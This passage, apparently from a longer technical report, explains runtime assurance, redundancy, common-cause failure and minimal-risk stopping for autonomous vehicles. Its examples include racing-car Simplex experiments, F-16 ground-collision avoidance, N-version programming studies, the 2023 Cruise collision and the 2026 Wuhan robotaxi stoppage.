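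Musau and colleagues tested a switch to a backup controller on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, the software takes the AI controller's command and spends up to 25 milliseconds calculating a chain of boxes that together contain every position the car could reach in the next second if it held that command. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the backup takes over until the AI controller has proposed safe commands for 1.5 seconds. The boxes are deliberately too large, which causes some false alarms. If time remains, the software repeats the calculation in finer steps to shrink them.

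The researchers tried three controllers in simulated races, in twelve combinations of speed, obstacles and opponents, with five one-minute runs of each. Adding up the results gives these totals:

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Program following a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
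| Program steering towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gap-following program did worse with a backup. All ten of its collisions came at the lowest speed with two opponents, where it had not crashed without the backup. The backup was a cautious version of the same program, with a top speed of 0.3 m/s, and the researchers had not formally verified it. Slowing to 0.3 m/s among opponents moving at 0.5 m/s may have made the car a hazard. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by looking further ahead, but the backup then had control much more of the time.

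Allowing for uncertainty also reduces the time the neural network is in control. With an exact model and exact positions, it kept control 80% of the time. When the calculation allowed for errors of 30% in the model's parameters, its share fell to 45%. With 45% errors and a position estimated from sensor data, it fell to 1.6%. An engineer who fully allows for the errors in a poor model may therefore find that the AI controller hardly ever drives.

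### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

The designs so far replace an unsafe command entirely, so a braking backup switches the car from normal driving to full braking in one step. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. It uses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so *h* measures the remaining margin. If we ignore the delay, the braking car has *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), which is the gap to the obstacle minus the braking distance.

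The filter accepts a command *u* only if

*ḣ* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0,

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Rearranged, this means *ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*). The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. If the vehicle's controls can always satisfy this inequality, *h* is a control barrier function.

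For the car, the gap shrinks at speed *v* and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*, so *ḣ* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). Choosing *α*(*h*) = *h*, with time in seconds, turns the inequality into *u* ≤ *a*(*h*/*v* − 1). At 20 m/s, with brakes that can manage 6 m/s², the limits are as follows:

| Gap to obstacle (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | 26.7 | +2.0 |
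| 53.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 50.0 | 16.7 | −1.0 |
| 40.0 | 6.7 | −4.0 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6.0 |

If the AI controller is already braking at 2 m/s² with 50 metres to go, the filter does not change its command. If the controller would instead hold its speed, the filter makes it brake at 1 m/s². In general, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one by minimising the squared difference between them. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

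Designers can adjust how early the filter acts by changing *α*. With *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the car would have to brake at 2 m/s² even at 60 metres. A filter that acts earlier makes the ride smoother but interferes more with the AI controller.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding a large set for which the inequality always has a solution. The last row requires −6 m/s², which the car's brakes cannot deliver on the slippery road. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no permitted command.

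### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a version of this idea on F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the unverified controller in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery manoeuvre now. When that path, plus a buffer, meets the stored profile of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

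Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Recorded warnings sounded in the cockpit and his instructor shouted over the radio, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. If the system pulled up too early, pilots on low-level missions would turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. To find out how late a recovery should begin, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic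 recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft at 400 knots covers about 310 metres in that time.

Pilots can turn the system off, interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because faulty navigation data might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This leaves the aircraft without the system's protection until the fault clears.

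Auto GCAS has an easier job than a robotaxi's backup would. Mountains do not move, so engineers can map them beforehand, and a single manoeuvre is enough for almost any slope. A car's backup has to avoid moving objects, and it detects most of them with its own sensors.

### Wrong models and missed obstacles

A Simplex guarantee depends on its model matching reality, and Hobbs and colleagues state that significant deviations invalidate it. The slippery road and the delivery robot's square corners are both examples of such deviations. Engineers can widen the model's error bounds, but the racing-car results show the drawbacks of doing so.

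Errors in perception are harder to bound. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system, and Musau and colleagues assume that the car has access to its opponents' positions and speeds. These assumptions are reasonable in experiments about switching, but in traffic the decision module may get its picture of the road from the same learned software as the AI controller. If that software misses a pedestrian, the module calculates a stopping distance to the wrong object. The module would also let the car into a closed lane that the software classified as open.

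Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make Simplex the last layer of protection around vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models. They acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions affect the description of the world that the monitors depend on. They propose that perception software report "unknown" when it is too uncertain, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact. This would help with doubtful detections but not with confident mistakes. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs could also trigger the switch to the backup, but they carry no comparable guarantee.

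### Safe commands that ruin the trip

A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still prevent the car from completing its route. The car might skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or take a detour it lacks the fuel for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add route completion to the switching rule. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car stays safe and can still complete its route.

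They tested the monitor in a highway simulator by corrupting the planner's commands, in 108 runs per method. With no runtime assurance, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which checks only for driving hazards, detected none of the mission faults and also achieved 44%. The new monitor raised the figure to 73% and roughly halved the rate of restricted-area violations. In a smaller test with a learned controller, mission success rose from 28% to 75%.

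The simulator gave the monitor the locations of the restricted areas, whereas a robotaxi may not have the location of a newly closed lane. The monitor also rejected 8% of workable commands in runs without faults when it looked four steps ahead.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs that failed despite the new monitor. The fallback had taken over in all of them, and the monitor had detected the mission fault late or not at all in only 9. In most of the other 21, earlier detection would probably not have helped, because the fallback could do little more than slow down and follow its lane.

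## Redundant hardware and software, and failures that defeat both copies

Even a fully verified backup controller is useless if the fault that stopped the AI controller also cut the backup's power, or if the brakes have failed. Manufacturers therefore install spare steering, braking, power and computing as well. Engineers call each set of equipment that can do a job by itself a channel. If channels fail independently, adding a second one makes total failure far less likely, because two rare failures should almost never coincide. The actual benefit depends on how often one event disables both channels, which is hard to estimate.

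### Ways to arrange the channels

*Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the two systems that can shut down the reactor at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor on its own, so the reactor is unprotected only if both miss the same emergency. However, a false alarm in either system also shuts it down.

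Designers could instead require two channels to agree, or install three and follow the majority. Suppose each channel misses one needed stop in 1,000 and also calls for a stop on one in 1,000 occasions when nobody needs one. If the channels fail independently, the results are roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Misses a needed stop | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
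| Two channels, either can stop | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Steering is harder to duplicate than stopping because a disagreement between two computers, or two sensors, does not show which is wrong. Some older systems avoid the problem by switching to a safe state when their channels disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The aircraft can fly and land safely without this system. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree.

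A railway can respond to a fault by turning signals red, but a car at speed has no equivalent and still needs a working computer to control it. A car with three computers can follow the two that agree. A cheaper design pairs a main channel with a limited backup, like Waymo's earlier secondary computer, which could only pull over or stop. This design needs a way to decide when the main channel is no longer fit to drive, and both channels depend on that decision.

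Littlewood and Rushby describe a flight on which the choice between two redundant computers went wrong. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between tanks, and whichever was judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not transmit, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both pump computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Duplication did not help because the error was in the rule for judging which computer was healthy.

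### Motional's robotaxi

Motional, a Boston company backed by Hyundai, installs its automated driving system in the electric Hyundai IONIQ 5. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes the car's redundancy at a time when the company's passenger service in Las Vegas was still supervised:

- Computing: redundant controllers have independent power and communication paths.
- Steering and braking: the car has redundant systems for both, and redundant sensors for the steering angle.
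- Power: the vehicle has redundant supplies.
- Emergency braking: a separate system with its own sensors and control hardware runs alongside the main software and brakes to prevent or soften a frontal collision.
- Sensing: cameras, lidar and radar have overlapping fields of view, so that the car can still see all around if one sensor is briefly blocked or fails.

If the driving computer loses contact with the unit that passes its commands to the vehicle, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle can also brake if it detects the loss of the redundant communication links.

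Emergency braking is probably the most independent of these safeguards, but its function is narrow, and it would not react to a closed lane with no obstacle in it. Motional describes its braking, steering and power systems as "fail-safe and, where appropriate, fail-operational", but does not say which label applies to which system. It also publishes no failure rates for them, so outsiders can see that the car has two of most components but cannot calculate how often both would fail.

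Other makers duplicate similar parts. Zoox, which Amazon owns, puts two batteries in its robotaxi. EVMagz reports that if one battery stops working, the vehicle can still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors.

### What a small share of common failures does

Suppose two channels each fail with probability 1 in 10,000 per hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability

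0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take almost seven years to cover that many hours.

The beta-factor model adds common causes to this calculation. It splits each channel's failure rate *λ* into an independent part, (1 − *β*)*λ*, and a shared part, *βλ*, which disables all the channels at once. With *β* = 5%, the joint failure rate per hour is

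0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005 + 0.000000009.

That is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the rate for independent channels. The same fleet would now lose both channels in some car every five days.

Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, so halving *β* halves the joint rate. This also limits what engineers can gain by improving the channels. Making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce independent double failures a hundredfold, but shared ones only tenfold. Adding a third channel barely lowers the joint rate in this model, because the shared cause disables that channel too.

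The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the first failure within the hour. If a failed channel can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, independent failures disable both channels in about 0.8% of 1,000-hour periods, and shared causes do so in about 0.5%. Unless somebody tests the spare, for example by injecting faults, it may have failed unnoticed long before the car needs it.

In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand points out two weaknesses of the beta-factor model. The model assumes that each failure disables either one channel or all of them, so it cannot represent an event that disables two channels of three. It also holds the total failure rate constant, so if an engineer eliminates a shared cause and lowers *β* to match, the model counts those failures as independent instead of removing them.

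The value of *β* often comes from judgement. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, with about 40 questions about matters such as how far apart the channels are and who maintains them. The answers give a *β* between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves.

Field data suggest that these ranges can be too optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They estimated *β* for seven groups of equipment, including shutdown valves, fire dampers and gas detectors. Their estimates range from 11% to 20%, all above the checklist's 10% maximum. The industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For the two channels above, a *β* of 12% would mean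 12 joint failures per million hours instead of 5.

An offshore valve's *β* is not a sound estimate of a driving computer's, especially since the number of shared failures varied greatly even among the six installations. The study is still a reason to distrust a low *β* based only on a checklist.

### Finding what the channels share

Rausand separates the root cause of a failure, which explains why one part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. He writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same location, maintenance staff, procedures or software. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

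The failures need not be simultaneous. In one of Rausand's examples, damp air gradually ruins all the gas detectors in a room, and they may fail at long intervals. If technicians find one failed detector and only replace it, they miss the sign that the damp is damaging the others too.

Separate power supplies and separate wiring each remove a coupling factor from a robotaxi. Coupling is harder to remove from software, because two identical computers running the same program on the same sensor data will fail from the same programming error at the same moment. For that kind of failure, *β* is close to 100%. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, a second computer running the same software would most likely have made the same decision as the first. Whole fleets can also fail from a shared cause, as they did in the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage.

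### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

N-version programming is meant to prevent one software fault from defeating every copy. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the computer runs all of them, and a voter takes the majority answer. The expected benefit depended on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in an experiment published in 1986.

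Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

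Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities often failed together, so copying does not seem to explain the shared failures. The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

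The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Inexperience may have made the programs worse, but it does not fully explain why their faults overlapped. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

### Twenty-three AI models for the same job

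In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They gave 23 models the original specification and asked each to write one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests. The models came from several companies, but their training data overlapped.

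Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 tended to fail together, with two or more wrong on 429 tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if they failed independently. Using a different programming language made little difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many models calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

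Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted how often the majority was wrong. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single program to 131 for a group. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures per million, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173, so voting mainly protected against picking the worst program. The worst groups still failed 419 times per million because at least two of their members shared a mistake.

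These are errors in written code. Ron and colleagues did not test networks that interpret camera images, which may share more or fewer of their errors. Such networks do have a similar source of shared errors. If two networks are trained on the same recorded drives, their training data lacks the same situations, and if the same people labelled the images, both networks learn the same labelling mistakes. Shared errors would also weaken out-of-distribution detectors that rely on disagreement among networks.

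### Why separate work produces shared failures

Mathematical models of diversity attribute the overlap to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose 1% of road scenes are hard, and two networks each misread a random tenth of the hard scenes and none of the easy ones. Each network then fails on one scene in 1,000. Both fail on a hard scene with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and since 1% of scenes are hard, both fail on one scene in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The second network therefore reduces failures tenfold instead of a thousandfold, even though neither network influences the other.

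Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula. Let *θ* be the probability that a channel fails on a particular demand, which is higher for harder demands, and let *p* be its average over all demands. The probability that channels A and B both fail is then

*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both channels, and zero when difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other. It is negative when each channel is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then fails less often than two independent channels would. In the example, two networks with no hard scenes in common would never fail together.

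Designers should therefore look for channels that perform poorly under different conditions, and the most promising way to get them is to use different kinds of sensor. Cameras work poorly in the dark, but lidar doesn't because it supplies its own light. Radar works better than either in fog. Using different sensors doesn't help, however, if all the readings pass through one piece of software that misinterprets them. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, although Airbus used diverse programs elsewhere in its flight controls.

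Training the second network on different data can also make the two networks fail in different situations, provided the new data fills gaps in the old. Recordings from another city may add unfamiliar junctions but contain just as few coned-off freeways. Using a different method probably makes the failures differ more. A geometric check that brakes for anything solid in the car's path does not have to recognise the object, so it can stop the car for an overturned trailer even if the network's training data contained none. It will also brake for some harmless things, such as a drifting plastic bag.

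### Is diversity worth having without independence?

Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers cannot calculate the reliability of N-version programming by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, and advised against relying on it in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. They did not conclude that the technique fails, and Littlewood and Rushby think that many readers took the result too negatively. They point out that the experiments also show a considerable average benefit, and that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had flown an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure. Airbus also develops that software with great care, so it is unclear how much diversity contributed to this record.

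The AI-written programs support the same view, since groups of three failed less often on average despite their shared mistakes. But that average is little help to someone who has to approve one particular car, because a group of three might never fail or might fail 419 times in a million, depending on which programs are in it.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant copies fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. If two copies failed together once per 100 million hours, a company would have to run 1,000 test cars day and night for about 11 years, on average, to observe one such failure.

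### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way around the problem for one design, in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no critical design fault. Assessors estimate the probability that B is imperfect rather than how often it fails.

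The system can fail only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails on a demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect.

A's probability of failing on a demand can be multiplied by B's probability of being imperfect, even though multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels was wrong. When one fallible channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. B's imperfection does not depend on the demand, because B either has a fault somewhere or it does not. Once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a hard demand does not change the probability that B has a fault.

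In practice assessors know neither probability exactly, and both channels may have inherited the same misunderstanding from the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for causes common to both. In their example, A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and *C* is 1 in 100,000:

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002.

The system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000, and half of that comes from *C*. If assessors could justify a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for each channel, the product of the two would shrink to 1 in 100 million, but the total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000 because *C* would not change. British nuclear assessors follow a recommendation not to accept estimates below about 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failures.

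The value for *p*<sub>B</sub> is the weakest number in the example. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience in assessing the probability of imperfection, and chose 1 in 100 as a cautious figure. A single test failure during the final assessment would show that B is imperfect, and they would then have its makers replace it entirely.

The argument for a simple second channel applies better to a reactor than to a car. A reactor's second channel can monitor temperature and pressure, and it has one safe action. A car's second channel would have to recognise pedestrians to offer the same protection, which requires complex software. Either channel could also stop the car needlessly.

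A robotaxi could still use a possibly perfect channel for narrower jobs. One candidate is a watchdog circuit that brakes the car along a stored path, as UNICAR*agil*'s Safe Halt does. Engineers might be able to prove that such a circuit always reacts when the computer stops running, but it would not detect a bad decision by a computer that is still running.

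## Stopping the vehicle as a fallback

Waymo's earlier secondary computer, Motional's response to a lost link and UNICAR*agil*'s Safe Halt can all bring the car to a stop. Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop almost anywhere, so stopping is the usual last resort on the road. A stopped car cannot drive into anything, but it is an obstacle to other road users, and the risk depends on where it stands and for how long.

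### Three ways to stop

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) is a standard for minimal risk manoeuvres in light vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the automated driving system cannot return to normal driving by itself. The aim is the safest possible stop, not the quickest, and the car may break traffic rules to achieve it, for instance by stopping in a lane.

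The standard does not cover how an ADS detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the triggers.

There are three types of manoeuvre. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, works out what information a car needs to perform them. Adding the mechanical parts gives roughly this list:

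| Type | What the car does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering along the lane | Brakes, and preferably a view of the road ahead |
| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes while following its lane | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane's edges |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Changes lanes if necessary and stops on the shoulder | All of the above, a view of traffic beside and behind, a way to recognise the shoulder and any barrier, and usually enough power to keep moving |

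ISO 23793-1 sets detailed requirements only for the first two. Under the standard, a car may locate its lane from painted markings or, where there are none, from other evidence such as crash barriers or its position on a digital map.

A straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering, is meant for a car that can brake but cannot steer reliably. It works badly on bends. Suppose the car is doing 72 km/h on a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 40 metres and ends up about 0.8 metres from its intended path. If it brakes at 2 m/s², which gives the drivers behind more time to react, it needs 100 metres and ends up 5 metres from that path, in the next lane or against the barrier.

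None of the three types is available if the whole ADS has failed, because the MRM is an ADS function. The vehicle itself then needs what the standard calls a "failure mitigation strategy", which brings it to a controlled stop along its path without the ADS.

### Choosing among the stops

Designers usually rank stopping on the shoulder first, stopping in the car's own lane second and stopping in a straight line last. The car takes the best option it can still perform. If another part fails on the way, the car can switch to a simpler manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane instead of on the shoulder, but it generally does not switch to a more complex one.

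The Keio researchers examined how failed sensors reduce these options on a highway. Their model car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. If it loses the cameras that detect lane markings, both lane changes and lane keeping become hazardous. If it loses its view of the traffic on one side, only lane changes to that side become hazardous. A failure that hides the vehicle in front makes braking hard to judge.

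Their strategy fills each blind area with a virtual object, in case a car is hidden there. It then calculates the time to a collision with the real and virtual objects and uses this to choose a manoeuvre. In simulations of three highway scenarios, this reduced the risk of collision. But in their hazard analysis, the researchers assume that a failed sensor sends no data. A radar that reports an empty lane when a truck is in it would defeat the strategy, because the software would not detect a blind area to fill.

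*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also argues for a hierarchy of stopped states, because a car can lose many combinations of abilities. If only one kind of stop were permitted, designers would have to choose between stopping on the shoulder, which a damaged car may be unable to do, and stopping in the lane, which exposes an undamaged car to needless risk.

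### A quiet street and an elevated road

The same stop can be almost harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The table below compares a car stopped for two hours on a quiet street with one stopped for two hours in the middle lane of an elevated road. The traffic figures are hypothetical. Drivers are assumed to take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 6 m/s².

| | Quiet street | Elevated road, middle lane |
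|---|---|---|
| Speed of traffic | 30 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Distance a driver needs to stop | 18 m | 74 m |
| Impact speed if the driver first sees the car from 50 m | No impact | 62 km/h |
| Vehicles approaching in its lane | 120 | 2,400 |
| Chance of a collision if one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid the car | 0.12% | 2.4% |

The last row probably understates the difference, because drivers are more likely to miss a stopped car when they have less time to react and do not expect one. But a traffic jam behind the car would slow everyone down, so the risk on the elevated road should be highest in the first few minutes. The passenger can step onto the pavement on the quiet street, but on the elevated road she has to either stay in a car that could be hit or walk across live lanes.

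The chance of a collision depends as much on how long the car stands there as on the traffic. If staff removed the car from the elevated road within ten minutes, only 200 vehicles would approach it and the chance would fall to 0.2%.

These figures also show why a fixed ranking can give the wrong answer. Suppose a car has lost some of its side sensors, and moving to the shoulder would carry a 1% chance of a collision. Moving over is better than spending two hours in the middle lane, even with some remaining risk on the shoulder. If help is ten minutes away, staying put is better, and on the quiet street it is better for either wait. (This treats all collisions as equally bad, although a slow sideswipe is usually less serious than a rear-end crash at 62 km/h.) The best stop therefore depends on the traffic and how soon help can arrive, as well as on what still works in the car.

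### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco street and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. With the woman trapped underneath, it then started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The distance comes from *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026), an article mainly about Baidu's robotaxis.

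Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. It told NHTSA that the software had classified the impact as a side collision, so the car had tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. The brakes, steering and motor all worked. Moving to the roadside was the right choice by the usual ranking, but the car had not detected that a person was underneath it.

A ranking by remaining capability does not protect against this kind of mistake. One remedy is a rule that a car must not move after a collision until something has confirmed that nobody is under or against it. But cars would then block lanes after minor bumps, sometimes until a remote worker has looked at the camera images, which may not show what is under the car.

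Cruise was already under pressure over cars that stopped too readily. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* describes an NHTSA investigation that began in December 2022, after reports of inappropriate hard braking and complete stops. The agency analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and closed the case when Cruise agreed to a recall. A manufacturer has to reduce unnecessary stops without causing cars to move when they should stay stopped, and making its cars quicker to clear the lane could make an accident like the one in October more likely.

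Cruise also made its situation worse afterwards. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) note in *When Stopping Fails* that the dragging was "initially not fully disclosed". The company suspended its driverless service nationwide later that month.

### A hundred robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, has its largest driverless operation in China there. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and that police, transport officials and company staff went to the cars.

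In a statement early the next morning, police said the preliminary cause was a "system failure" and that nobody was hurt. Reuters, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes a count of more than 100 to the police statement.

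Passengers' options depended on where their cars had stopped. One car halted just after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, and customer service reported a network fault. The passenger then opened the door and walked away. Other passengers were stuck in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out.

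The Jiemian News report *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the fullest passenger account, from Lu Guanggu. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and he said a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and about half an hour after the car stopped, a recorded voice blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If Lu's account is right, the car could still drive, and it stood in fast traffic because of how its designers had programmed it to respond.

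#### Collisions

The police statement mentions no injuries, but the stops appear to have caused crashes. Wang describes online videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Slashdot's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways* quotes a WIRED report in which a witness confirmed driving past a white minivan that had run into the back of a stationary robotaxi. The robotaxi was heavily damaged, but the two people beside the vehicles looked unharmed. According to the same report, photos and videos on social media showed at least two other collisions that day.

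Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, states that there were no accidents or injuries. The police also reported no injuries, but the claim that there were no accidents is hard to reconcile with the witness's account and the videos. It may be a loose rendering of "no injuries".

#### The cause

The evidence for a lost connection is suggestive but indirect. It consists mainly of the messages passengers received and the opinion of Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University. He told Jiemian that when so many cars stop at once, a breakdown in communication with the company's central systems is more likely than a failure of the driving software. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking a hundred days since the stoppage, stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud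 platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but it named no source.

A lost connection would explain both the simultaneous stops and the trouble with the SOS buttons, but so would a fault in the central systems while the network was still working. A customer service worker or a recorded message might well call either one a "network issue".

Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but no official finding had appeared by early September. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, although regulators had by then completed an industry-wide safety review. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), published on 5 September, still reported no public explanation from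 Baidu and no details of what it had changed.

The service had partly reopened by then. In early August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again book cars in three districts. Later that month, Baidu updated the risk notice in its booking app. The notice lists network faults, communication failures and power failures among the risks that passengers accept. This is not evidence of what happened in March, since a lawyer would probably include these risks in any case.

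#### One stop and a hundred stops

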